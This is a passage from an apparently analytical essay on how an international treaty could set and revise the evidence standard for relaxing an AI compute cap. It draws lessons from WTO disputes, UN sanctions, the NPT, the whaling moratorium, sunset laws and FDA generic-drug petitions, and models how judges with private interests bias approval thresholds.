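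The Appellate Body also limited how far a government can rely on doubt. It described insufficient evidence as a "transitory" state. Scientists can always do more research, so the possibility of further study does not by itself make the evidence insufficient. The government has to identify what is missing and how it will try to find it. It does not have to guarantee results, so it can probably keep its rule even if its honest research keeps failing.

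It would be useful to impose this duty on states that want to keep a compute cap. They would have to say what they needed to know, and a state that voted against an exemption for a sealed experiment above the cap would find it hard to claim that it was seeking evidence. But the duty's effect depends on how well it is enforced. In the beef dispute, the Appellate Body found the facts too contested to decide whether the provisional ban was lawful. Europe and the United States settled in 2009, when Europe agreed to import more beef from untreated cattle, and the provisional ban was still in force twenty years after it began.

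Even a clear ruling would not have ended the ban, because the WTO cannot repeal a member's law. In 1999 it had authorised the United States to impose tariffs on about $117 million of European trade a year, and European governments evidently thought keeping the ban was worth the tariffs. The Appellate Body lost the ability to hear appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

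Strict enforcement also has a drawback. Lang (2008) worries about the consequences for a government that fails to seek more evidence or review its rule in time, and thinks the case law could make effective food-safety regimes harder to design. If a late review makes a rule unlawful, the public loses its protection because officials were slow, even though the danger is as great as before. An AI tribunal might do better to order a review by a fixed date, and let the cap rise slightly only if the members ignored the order.

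### Whose veto counts

The UN Security Council has used several defaults for sanctions. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and set no end date. After the war it tied most of them to disarmament and promised to review them every 60 days. But it could lift them only by passing another resolution, so either the United States or Britain could keep them in place with its veto. The legal scholar David Caron called this a "reverse veto". In 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said her government did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. The following year, after Iraq stopped co-operating with inspectors, the Council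 suspended the reviews.

The sanctions lasted until May 2003, after the American-led invasion. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It had done so in secret and kept poor records, so it could not prove the weapons were gone. It is still debatable whether the Council was wrong to keep the sanctions, because the same investigators thought Saddam Hussein hoped to revive some of his weapons programmes once the sanctions ended. But Iraq had little reason to co-operate when one permanent member had announced that disarmament would not be enough to end them.

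Partly in response, the Council began to put time limits on sanctions. In May 2000 it imposed an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war, for 12 months. The two countries made peace that December, and the embargo expired the next May. Time limits also meant that a permanent member could use its veto to end sanctions, not just to keep them in place. In August 2023, 13 members voted to renew sanctions on people who had obstructed a peace agreement in Mali, but Russia vetoed the renewal and the sanctions ended.

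A restriction can also continue by default while its inspections lapse unless renewed. UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed yearly renewal. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, so the panel closed while the sanctions stayed in force. If an AI treaty made its cap permanent but funded its inspectors for three years at a time, one hostile government might be able to stop inspections by blocking the next round of funding, without having to lift the cap.

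In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in return. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, so Resolution 2231 set up a procedure known as snapback (UN News, 2025). If a party to the deal complains of a significant breach, the Council must vote within 30 days on a draft resolution to *continue* the relief, rather than one to restore the sanctions. If the draft fails, the old sanctions return.

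| Case | What the Council votes on | If no resolution passes |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1990–2003 | Ending the sanctions | Sanctions continue |
| Mali, 2017–2023 | Renewing the sanctions | Sanctions end |
| Iran, after a complaint | Continuing the relief | Sanctions return |

In each case, one permanent member can produce the result in the right-hand column.

The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, but most of the Council held that it no longer had the right because it had left the deal two years earlier. France, Germany and the United Kingdom tried on 28 August 2025. The Council voted on a draft to continue the sanctions relief on 19 September. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes for the draft, nine against and two abstentions. The draft fell five votes short, so it failed without a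 veto. A week later Russia and China failed to win a six-month delay, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

The snapback depended very little on proof. The British representative told the Council that a party only had to give notice of what it *believed* was significant non-performance. France did offer evidence, citing reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal. China blamed the American withdrawal for Iran's conduct, and Russia denied that there was any legal ground for snapback. The procedure did not require the Council to settle any of these disputes before the sanctions came back.

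The power to use snapback was due to expire in October 2025, as Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025) notes, so the three European governments had to act by September or lose it. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, they believed Iran never engaged seriously with the offer. Iran called its own proposals good and workable. Afterwards Iran refused to recognise the restored sanctions, as did Russia and China, two permanent members of the Security Council.

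Snapback could help an AI treaty, because a cautious government might accept a cap of 10^25 FLOP if it knew it could restore the 10^24 cap on its own. But snapback only withdraws permission and does not undo what was done under it. Restoring sanctions on Iran did not remove the more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium it had accumulated by June 2025, and restoring a cap would not delete the models developers had trained in the meantime. A rival could also trigger snapback in bad faith, perhaps during another country's largest training run. Requiring three complaints instead of one would reduce that risk, but it would also make each government less sure it could restore the cap.

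### The treaty that stopped expiring

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. In return, the five promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. During drafting in the 1960s, West Germany and Italy, among others, resisted giving up nuclear weapons for ever. The compromise was a term of 25 years from 1970, after which a majority of the members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

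That decision came at a conference in New York in April and May 1995, which 175 of the 178 members attended. The five nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension. Many others feared this would let the five keep their weapons permanently and escape pressure to disarm. Eleven states, including Indonesia, Iran and Nigeria, instead proposed a series of 25-year terms, which would have made the treaty's supporters justify it again in 2020.

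Supporters of the indefinite extension secured it by making commitments in return. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* recounts that South Africa and Indonesia proposed linking the extension to a stronger system of reviews and a set of disarmament principles. More than 100 states had sponsored a draft for indefinite extension, so it was clear how a vote would go, and on 11 May the conference adopted the extension without a vote. The Acronym Institute (1995), a disarmament group that followed the conference, described the result as a "politically binding package". The nuclear powers agreed to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, to pursue negotiations on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, and to make systematic efforts to reduce their arsenals. A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

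Governments finished negotiating the nuclear test ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force. Serious negotiations on fissile material never began, and the Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Russia and the United States did cut their arsenals deeply, mostly under agreements with each other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all failed to agree on a final document, but the treaty remained in force.

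States without nuclear weapons thus had one strong chance to bargain, and they used it to get promises they could not enforce. The trade may still have been good for them, since many were safer if their neighbours did not build nuclear weapons either. A country with no frontier AI company would be in a similar position if a treaty let the leading countries keep their existing models while everybody else stayed below a cap. It might accept this for ten years in exchange for access to those models, but it would be unwise to accept a permanent extension before receiving that access.

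### A review promised by 1990

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* required the Commission to keep the ban under review on the best scientific advice and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider other catch limits.

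Members voted for the whaling ban for different reasons. Some thought scientists knew too little about whale numbers to set safe limits, while others thought killing whales was wrong. Better science could satisfy the first group, but the second would want to keep the ban whatever the scientists found.

Changing a catch limit requires a three-quarters majority of the members who vote. The ban's supporters reached that majority in 1982, with 25 of 32 votes, and its opponents have since needed the same majority to lift it. By 1990 the scientists had assessed some stocks, but the Commission left every limit at zero. Its Scientific Committee then designed a cautious way of calculating catches, which allowed no catch from a stock below 54% of its original size. When the Commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest.

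The Commission accepted the method in 1994 but did not use it. It first wanted further work, including a system of inspectors and observers, which was still unfinished five years later (International Whaling Commission, 1999). Talks on the system collapsed in the mid-2000s. The demand for inspectors was reasonable, because Soviet fleets had secretly killed well over 100,000 more whales than they reported. But it also gave countries that opposed all whaling a respectable reason to delay. As with the driftnet moratorium, the test changed after the evidence had come in.

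In 2006 the members declared by 33 votes to 32 that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, since setting a catch limit would have required 49 of those 65 votes. Japan tried again in 2018 and lost, with 27 votes for and 41 against. It left the Commission the next year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway had objected to the moratorium at the start, as the rules allow, and has hunted commercially since 1993. In October 2026 Antigua and Barbuda and its allies proposed a resolution aimed at reviving commercial whaling, but it was withdrawn on the last day of the meeting (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

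If the whaling ban was meant to prevent extinction, keeping it in full was probably a mistake, because the Commission could have allowed small catches from the healthiest stocks decades ago. The ban did protect individual whales, so keeping it was not a mistake if that was the aim. The members never had to choose between these aims, because the review clause did not require them to give reasons for keeping the ban.

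An AI moratorium could easily attract a similar coalition. Some governments would sign because they feared losing control of AI, and others to protect jobs or slow a rival. Proof that the systems were controllable would win over only the first group. A state that expected to ask for relaxation should therefore try to get the reasons for the restriction written into the treaty, along with a rule that votes to keep it must rest on those reasons. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, but without one the review may address a question that few of the voting governments care about.

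Whaling also shows the danger of a restriction that never loosens. The countries that most wanted to hunt ended up outside it, and no international body set their catch limits. The whales survived because only a few countries wanted to hunt and demand for the meat was weak. A compute cap would probably fail if the United States or China left.

### Do deadlines produce real reviews?

In a 2001 article that used the NPT as a case study, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued that governments limit a treaty's term when they do not know how its benefits will be divided. They try the agreement, learn who gains, and then renegotiate. She also argued that the harder it is to tell a bad deal from a run of bad luck, the longer the first term should be. In 2005, she tested her ideas on a random sample of treaties and found that states facing more uncertainty about the future were more likely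 to set a limited term.

By this reasoning, an AI treaty should have a fixed term, since few subjects are more uncertain. But Koremenos mainly explains why governments agree to deadlines, and she says less about whether they examine the evidence when a deadline arrives. National legislatures have more experience with such reviews.

Days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people in November 1974, the British Parliament passed emergency powers against terrorism that were to last six months. Parliament renewed or re-enacted them for about 25 years, often after short and thinly attended debates, and then replaced them with a permanent law.

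American states tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and within about five years some three dozen states had followed. These laws closed government agencies on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took so much time. Many reviews covered the boards that license occupations such as hairdressing, yet the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Licence holders had much more reason to attend the hearings than customers, who paid only slightly more for a haircut. Texas, where a permanent commission with its own staff carries out the reviews, did better and has abolished or merged dozens of agencies.

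The expiry dates in the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, made a difference only once legislators had new information. Sixteen provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two. One of those two was the legal basis for collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans, a programme that most members of Congress knew little about. After Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013, the next expiry date, in June 2015, forced a real debate, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

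The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons is the closest example of a restriction that came up for renewal when the evidence was inconclusive. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year sunset clause. In 2004 a team led by the criminologist Christopher Koper told the Justice Department that it was too early to judge the ban's effect on gun crime, because the law had exempted the huge stock of large magazines people already owned. The team added that if Congress renewed the ban, its effect might be too small to measure reliably. The ban expired that September without a decisive vote in Congress, whereas a review clause would have kept it in force on the same evidence.

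These cases suggest that a deadline does not reliably lead to a serious review or to the end of a restriction. Legislators tend to renew a restriction when an organised group wants it renewed, as with licensing, or when they fear blame for a disaster, as with terrorism laws. They tend to let it lapse when its opponents are better organised than its supporters. Either outcome is plausible for AI restrictions. A government that voted to end a cap would risk blame for any later catastrophe, but AI companies would lobby hard to have the cap ended.

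### Hold-outs and preparation

Critics of sunset clauses object that a deadline gives bargaining power to anyone whose vote is needed for renewal. The European Union's sanctions on Russia, for example, lapse every six months unless all the member states renew them. In March 2025 Hungary threatened to block the renewal of sanctions on about 2,400 people and organisations. The other governments removed four people from the list to win Hungary's consent, rather than because of new evidence about the war.

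An AI treaty could reduce a single member's power to demand favors for its renewal vote by lowering the number of votes needed. Suppose ten members of a 15-member council support renewal. If renewal takes ten votes, any one of them can demand a favor. If it takes eight, three of them would have to hold out together. The European Union made a similar change in December 2025, when it froze the Russian central bank's assets under a legal power that does not require unanimity, so the freeze no longer needs a vote every six months.

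A review clause does not get rid of hold-outs, either. It gives the same power to those who want to keep the restriction, as Iraq and the whaling nations discovered. Hold-outs sometimes use this power well. States without nuclear weapons could demand disarmament promises in 1995 only because the NPT needed an extension. Brazil might demand medical models for its hospitals when a compute cap came up for renewal, and it would have no comparable opportunity under a permanent cap.

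The second objection is that developers would prepare for the expiry date, as Japan's navy did in the 1930s. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons, and any member could end it after 1936 by giving two years' notice. When Japan gave notice in December 1934, its navy was already planning the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. Shipbuilders began work on it in November 1937.

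AI developers could move much faster. Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP expires with nothing to replace it, and a company has spent the last year of the treaty assembling 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. It could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the old cap, in less than 12 days. If the cap had lapsed only because the council was deadlocked, its members would have less than two weeks to break the deadlock before the run finished.

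Members could reduce the danger by voting a year before the expiry date, to leave time to negotiate if the first vote failed. They could also keep separate limits on large clusters of chips, which would make it harder for developers to prepare. Neither measure removes the incentive to prepare. Developers would also prepare under a review clause if they expected to win the vote, but they would risk more, since a deadlock would leave their new chips idle.

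The most useful safeguard is probably to loosen the cap at expiry instead of ending it. If it rose from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, a hold-out could threaten the other members with a tenfold increase but not with the end of all limits, and a company with 100,000 chips would still have no use for most of them. Members who supported the cap would still have to defend it on a fixed date. A ban on superintelligence has no halfway point, so under a sunset clause its survival would depend on a single vote.

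## How an interest in delay distorts the test

Members vote on a cap again at each deadline or review, but they may stand to gain or lose money or power from the result. A country whose companies lead the field may profit from a freeze that holds rivals back, and a company with idle chips would profit if the freeze ended early. The earlier formula for the standard of proof assumed a judge who counts everybody's gains and losses equally. A private interest changes how much evidence the judge requires from an applicant.

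### The threshold with a private gain

That formula weighs the gain from lifting a restriction (B) against the loss from a catastrophe (L) that has probability p. Let d be the judge's private gain if the restriction stays. Keeping it is now worth d instead of zero, so the judge lifts it only when (1 − p)B − pL is greater than d, which is the same as

p < (B − d)/(B + L)

If B is 1 and L is 1,000, as before, a d of 0.8 lowers the threshold from 0.1% to 0.02%. A system that has passed the earlier test four times still has a 0.03% chance of being dangerous, so it needs a fifth pass.

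| Private gain from delay (d) | Highest acceptable chance of danger | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.02% | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.001% | 7 |
| 1 or more | None | No number is enough |

A judge with a moderate interest in delay will require at most one more test from the applicant. Once d reaches B, no evidence can persuade the judge. This can easily happen, because governments tend to count only their own share of the benefits. If a country expects a tenth of B, its government will never vote to lift the restrictions once delay is worth 0.1 to it.

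Other members can't infer a judge's private gain, d, from its vote. A judge with a private gain of 0.8 votes exactly like an honest judge who thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as the others think. A biased judge is also unlikely to admit that it uses a different threshold, and would more likely say that the test is unreliable, which may be true.

The voting rule determines how much harm a biased judge can do. If three members of a 15-member council each gain 0.8 from delay, and a system has passed four tests, the other twelve vote to raise the cap. It rises if twelve votes are enough. If the vote must be unanimous, the cap stays where it is until the member who gains most from delay agrees to raise it.

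A bias toward lifting the restriction loosens the standard. A judge who bears only a fraction s of the loss lifts the restriction when p is below B/(B + sL). A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so if an accident did ten times that much damage, the company would bear a tenth of the loss. Its threshold would be about 1%, and the system would need only two passes. If the company bore a hundredth of the loss, the threshold would be 9% and one pass would be enough. A private bonus for lifting has less effect. If the judge collects a bonus as large as B whether or not an accident follows, the threshold only doubles, to 0.2%, and the system still needs three passes.

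Bias arises when a judge's expected share of the gains differs from its expected share of the losses. A small stake alone doesn't cause bias, since a country that expects 3% of both applies the same threshold as the whole world would. The shares can differ even when the risk is human extinction. The head of an AI company would die along with everyone else, but if they count only their own life, they ignore eight billion others while perhaps expecting a large part of the profits.

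### Who pays for the evidence

As Kaplow noted, the standard of proof also affects how much evidence the parties gather.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model this with two players. The applicant pays for research and gains a fixed amount from approval, whether or not the product is any good. The judge gains from approving a good product, loses from approving a bad one, and pays nothing for the research. Results come in gradually and both players see them. The applicant can give up at any time. The outcome depends on who can insist on what:

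| Rule | Evidence when the judge approves | When the applicant gives up after bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant may ask only once | Just enough to make approval worthwhile | Latest |
| The judge can always ask for more | Most | Earliest |
| The judge fixes the standard in advance | In between | In between |

A judge who can always ask for more evidence will do so even without a private interest in delay. When the evidence only just justifies approval, the expected benefits equal the expected losses, so the judge loses nothing by waiting and another result might improve the decision. The applicant foresees this and gives up sooner when early results are poor, so some good products are never approved. Henry and Ottaviani prove that the judge and the applicant both do better if the judge commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard.

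As a rough example, suppose each test costs $250 million and one failure ends the application. With the earlier figures, an applicant has a 59% chance of passing four tests in a row, and applying is worthwhile if approval would bring it more than about $1.4 billion. If the judge requires five passes, that threshold rises to about $1.8 billion. A country that expects $1.5 billion from better hospital software would apply under the four-pass standard but not under the five-pass standard, so requiring a fifth pass would leave the judge with no test results.

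Henry and Ottaviani also find that when research is expensive enough, society does best if the applicant may apply only once and the judge's decision is final. Under that rule, the judge gains nothing on average from approvals, and the applicant keeps the whole surplus. Society still benefits in the model because the applicant's profit counts as a social gain. The result transfers poorly to AI because treaty members have little reason to count a foreign company's profit that way.

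The case for fixing the standard in advance transfers better, but the judge in the model dislikes delay because it holds back good products. A judge who benefits from delay would willingly commit to a standard that nobody could meet. Members would therefore need to fix the standard when they sign the treaty, before they know who will be ahead when the first request arrives.

### When the standard should move

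McClellan (2022) proves in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* that when an applicant pays for the tests and can quit, the best standard depends on how the research has gone so far. A regulator who ran and paid for the tests itself would keep one standard throughout. With a paying applicant, the standard starts out fixed. If bad results bring the applicant to the point of quitting, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the research going, and does not raise it again if results improve. If the evidence gets bad enough, the regulator lets the applicant quit.

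The regulator never lowers its standard below the point at which approval stops being worthwhile. In the earlier example, members might begin by asking for a chance of danger of at most 0.02% and ease this towards 0.1% for a developer whose first tests went badly, but they would not accept 0.2%. McClellan suggests that the FDA did something similar for Alzheimer's disease in 2018 when, after many drugs had failed, it proposed dropping one of its criteria for a successful trial. The drawback is that products approved after long research are more often bad than those approved quickly. Members might accept this drawback for a relaxation they can reverse.

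The best rule is different when the applicant privately knows something about its product. The regulator can then offer a fast track, which starts with a low standard but becomes much stricter if results fall below a set level. An applicant that exaggerates its confidence is more likely to fall below that level, so it has less reason to exaggerate. The UN General Assembly also raised the standard for the driftnet fleets, but nobody had told them in advance what would trigger the change. A treaty could offer a fast track to a developer that claimed to have a safer training method, provided that it stated the trigger in advance.

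McClellan finds that when applicants know things about their products that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can benefit if tests cost applicants more, because those with doubtful products are less willing to pay. A treaty's agency that paid for every test would lose this signal, but Brazil might never apply if it had to pay for all the tests itself.

### What drug companies did with a right to object

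For decades, drug makers have had a strong interest in delaying their competitors' approvals. A brand-name drug loses 45% to 90% of its market share within a year of the first generic version going on sale. With six or more generics on the market, their price falls to a quarter of the brand's. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (Feldman et al., 2017) notes that even a few months' delay can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars.

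Since the 1970s, anyone has been able to send the FDA a "citizen petition", which was meant for ordinary people with concerns about food or medicine. Carrier and Minniti, in *Citizen Petitions* (2016), examined every petition from 2011 to 2015 that asked the agency to act against a pending generic drug. Brand-name companies filed 92% of them. The FDA also rejected 92% of the petitions, up from 81% in the previous decade.

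The timing of the petitions was also suspicious. Carrier and Minniti report that 39% were filed within six months of the end of a patent or other exclusive right, though they describe this figure as a share of petitions in one passage and of brand products in another. The FDA granted only 2% of these late petitions. Bayer filed a petition one day before the patent on its contraceptive device Mirena expired. Petitions more than doubled in length over the five years, and the FDA granted only 3% of those that were longer than average.

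One company, ViroPharma, sent the agency 24 petitions and 22 other filings about a single drug for a gut infection. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (Carrier, 2018) reports that the Federal Trade Commission sued in 2017, alleging that the filings contained no supporting clinical data and had cost hundreds of millions of dollars by delaying generics. The courts dismissed the case because the company had stopped years earlier and the Commission had not shown that it was about to start again.

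The denial rate looks less damning in the FDA's own figures. Its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* lists 105 petitions resolved in fiscal years 2011 to 2015. The FDA denied 72 and fully granted only three, but it partly granted 26, about a quarter. Some of those partial successes may have been trivial. Still, a petitioner with a selfish motive can raise a valid point, and a reviewer who rejected every objection from an interested party would miss some real dangers.

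Researchers also dispute how much delay the petitions caused. The FDA reported only ten delayed approvals between 2008 and 2015, but it counts no delay if it answers a petition within the 150-day legal deadline, even if its staff would otherwise have approved the generic sooner. Carrier and Minniti found six cases in which the FDA approved a generic on the same day it rejected a petition. The petition may have held up the approval, or the agency may have held back its answer so that the brand company could not challenge it in court before the approval. The USC Schaeffer Center concludes that petitions delay at least some generics, but that nobody fully knows how often or at what cost.

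Congress had tried to stop the abuse in 2007. It forbade the FDA to delay a generic because of a petition unless public health required it, set the deadline, and made petitioners certify that they had not held back their objections. It also let the agency summarily reject a petition that was meant mainly to cause delay and raised no valid issue on its face. The number of petitions rose anyway. By 2018 the FDA had never used this power, because it could not tell a petitioner's purpose from the petition, and a hasty rejection might let a real danger through.

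Another approach seems to have worked better. The FDA said in draft guidance in October 2018, and in final guidance a year later, that it might publicly identify petitions meant mainly to cause delay and refer them to the Federal Trade Commission. It resolved 21 petitions in the fiscal year that ended just before the draft, eight the next year and three in 2023. The agency says only that its guidance may have contributed to the decline, and the lawsuit against ViroPharma may also have frightened companies. The threat probably mattered more than its use, since FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* records only one finding in 2022 that a petition was meant mainly to cause delay, and the following year's report records none.

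A brand-name drug company can only try to slow the FDA down, but a government with an interest in delaying AI could have a vote, and perhaps a veto, on the council that decides whether to lift the restrictions.

### Withholding the samples

Drug companies could also obstruct the gathering of evidence. To win approval, a generic maker has to show that the body absorbs its version in the same way as the original, so it needs samples of the original to test. It can usually buy them through ordinary channels. The FDA explains in its advice to generic companies that the original manufacturers of some drugs restrict distribution, either by choice or under a safety programme that the FDA requires.

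Some makers used these safety programmes as a reason to refuse to sell. According to the findings in a bill before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2019), the FDA told Congress that this had delayed generics and that many developers had complained that they could not get samples. For a while the FDA published a list of the drugs involved to draw attention to the problem.

Congress went further in December 2019 with the CREATES Act. A developer that cannot buy samples promptly on "commercially reasonable" terms can now sue for an order to sell and a monetary award, as Covington's *CREATES Act Becomes Law* (2020) explains. If the drug is under a safety programme, the developer first asks the FDA for authorisation to receive the samples. Once the FDA agrees, the brand company can no longer argue that its rival might handle them dangerously. The agency has issued 60 authorisations and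 refused two, according to Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline*.

An AI treaty could run into the same problem. A state that wanted a higher cap might need to compare its safeguards with those of a leading company, or see how the company's largest models behaved in tests. The company could refuse on security grounds, and would sometimes be right to, since a stolen model is more dangerous than a stolen drug. Following the American solution, the treaty could let its agency decide whether the state would handle the material safely, and penalize companies that still refused. Where the risk of theft was too high, the agency could run the comparison itself and release only the results.

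### Who would gain from an AI freeze

People often assume that the leaders want restrictions and everybody else wants them gone. The interests are more mixed than that.

| Party | Gain from a longer freeze | Gain from an early end |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | Keeps its lead, if rivals cannot catch up under the cap | Restarts first, with the most chips and engineers |
| Leading company | Sells its existing models without paying for larger ones or facing new rivals | Earns a return on data centres built for larger models |
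| Follower | Catches up while the leader stands still | Little, until it can afford to train above the cap |
| Open-weight developer | Competes with closed models that have stopped improving | Can publish stronger models, if the new rules allow it |

Companies behind the leader may turn out to be the firmest supporters of a freeze. A company that can afford a training run of 10^24 FLOP but not one of 10^25 has nothing to gain from a higher cap and much to lose, because once it has caught up with the leader at the cap, lifting the cap would let the leader pull ahead again. A freeze protects the leader's position in the first year, but if rivals are closing the gap by year three, the leader will want the cap lifted.

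Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. Because nobody can recall a published model, members might raise the cap only for developers that keep control of their models. Companies with closed models would then lose their cheapest competitors. Those companies would have both a sound reason and a selfish one to support the condition, and members would have to judge it on its merits.

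Treaty inspectors whose jobs depend on the cap would also have some reason to find that it is still necessary. An evaluator that depends on developers for its next contract would have some reason to conclude that the cap can be lifted.

### The dispute over motives in September 2026

The argument about motives became public on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea within nine hours. Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls.

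That night David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees, for instance by setting rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

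Some of what the companies said supports the charge. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has, which would be easier for large companies than small ones. He also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage" or America's lead. He acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, so a joint slowdown could look much like a cartel. Berkowitz gives another unflattering explanation, that publicly endorsing safety may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a forced pause.

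But the companies also accepted some constraints without waiting for a law. Anthropic committed to giving the evaluators offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, and that it needed neither legislation nor an exemption from competition law before acting on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic later postponed a training run by at least six weeks.

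These costs are real but fairly small. OpenAI can still sell shares later, and Anthropic was still preparing its own listing. A company that was only pretending to care about safety could also survive a six-week delay. But the costs do count against the crudest version of the charge, that the companies would do nothing until the law bound their rivals too.

A company that takes up Sacks's dare and slows down alone shows that it will give something up for safety, but refusing doesn't prove that a company is insincere, because it may sincerely fear that a less careful rival would overtake it. Critics of the slowdown, including Sacks, also warned that it would let foreign adversaries catch up, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it protects the leading companies. Both could be true if the slowdown protected those companies from American start-ups and exposed them to Chinese competitors,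 though it would then be an odd way for them to protect their business.

The leaders' motives are probably mixed, but treaty members don't need to settle the question, because a company's motives don't show whether it is right that its models are dangerous or about when the danger has passed. Members can control how much a company or its government stands to gain from a decision that it helps to make.

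### Remedies

**Outside evaluators** can stop a biased judge from hiding a private interest behind an inflated estimate of danger. If independent reviewers put the chance at 0.03%, a member that votes against lifting has to defend its threshold openly. Evaluators cannot change the threshold, and they are useful only if neither side controls them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, the regulator assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less. A treaty could copy all three measures. Letting a developer choose its evaluator, as Anthropic and OpenAI currently can, is closer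 to Gujarat's old system.

**Compulsory disclosure** should cover objections as well as test results. Carrier would have the FDA publish every petition against a generic drug, how close to a patent's expiry it was filed, how much staff time it took, and how much delay it caused. An AI treaty's agency could keep a similar record of each member's objections. It could also set a deadline, perhaps 60 days after publishing an application, for members to raise any problem they could already have found. Members could still submit new evidence of danger at any time, because excluding a real warning would be worse than the delay the deadline prevented.

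**Recusal**, which keeps interested judges out of a decision, is standard in courts but would be hard to apply here. The UN Charter requires members of the Security Council to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes to which they are parties, but members have mostly ignored this rule for decades. The United States and China are unlikely to sit out decisions about their own companies, and almost every country has some interest in the result. Recusal is more realistic for individuals. A treaty could bar reviewers who own shares in AI companies or recently worked for one, and could stop governments from choosing the reviewers who assess their own developers.

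**Standing**, or the right to bring a case, would let states without frontier developers apply for relaxation, demand evidence and object to other states' requests. This would help when the leading states all prefer not to raise a question. But states without frontier developers aren't neutral either. A country that expects 0.1% of the benefits and 1% of the losses has a threshold ten times too strict, and would want five passes instead of four. Experience with citizen petitions is also discouraging. The FDA opened that procedure to everybody, but brand-name companies filed nearly all the petitions against generics. Governments that cannot afford experts would gain little from a right to take part, so the treaty would need to pay for some experts.

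**Payments by those who gain from delay** would deal with the bias most directly. If a party has to pay a levy t for as long as the restriction lasts, its threshold becomes (B − d + t)/(B + L). When t equals d, the levy cancels the private gain and the threshold returns to 0.1%. The levy doesn't have to match d exactly. With d at 0.8, a levy of 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.02% to 0.07%, and four passes are again enough. A levy of 1.8 would raise the threshold too far, to 0.2%, and three passes would be enough.

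The levy should depend on whether the restriction stays in force, not on how anyone votes, because tying it to votes would punish honest doubts about safety. It could be an annual charge on revenue from models that exceed the cap but were trained before it took effect, since the freeze protects these models from competition. The agency could spend the money on tests and on experts for poorer states, while still charging applicants part of the cost to discourage hopeless requests. The difficulty is that the countries with the most to pay would have to agree to the charge. They might do so at the start, in exchange for keeping their existing models.

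Payments can also correct the opposite bias. A developer that wanted to train above the cap could post a bond that it would forfeit if its model caused serious harm, so it would bear more of the loss. This works for damage the company could pay for. No company could post a bond large enough for a catastrophe a thousand times as large as the benefits, so for the largest steps members would have to keep developers out of the decision.

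## Rules that divide the burden between both sides

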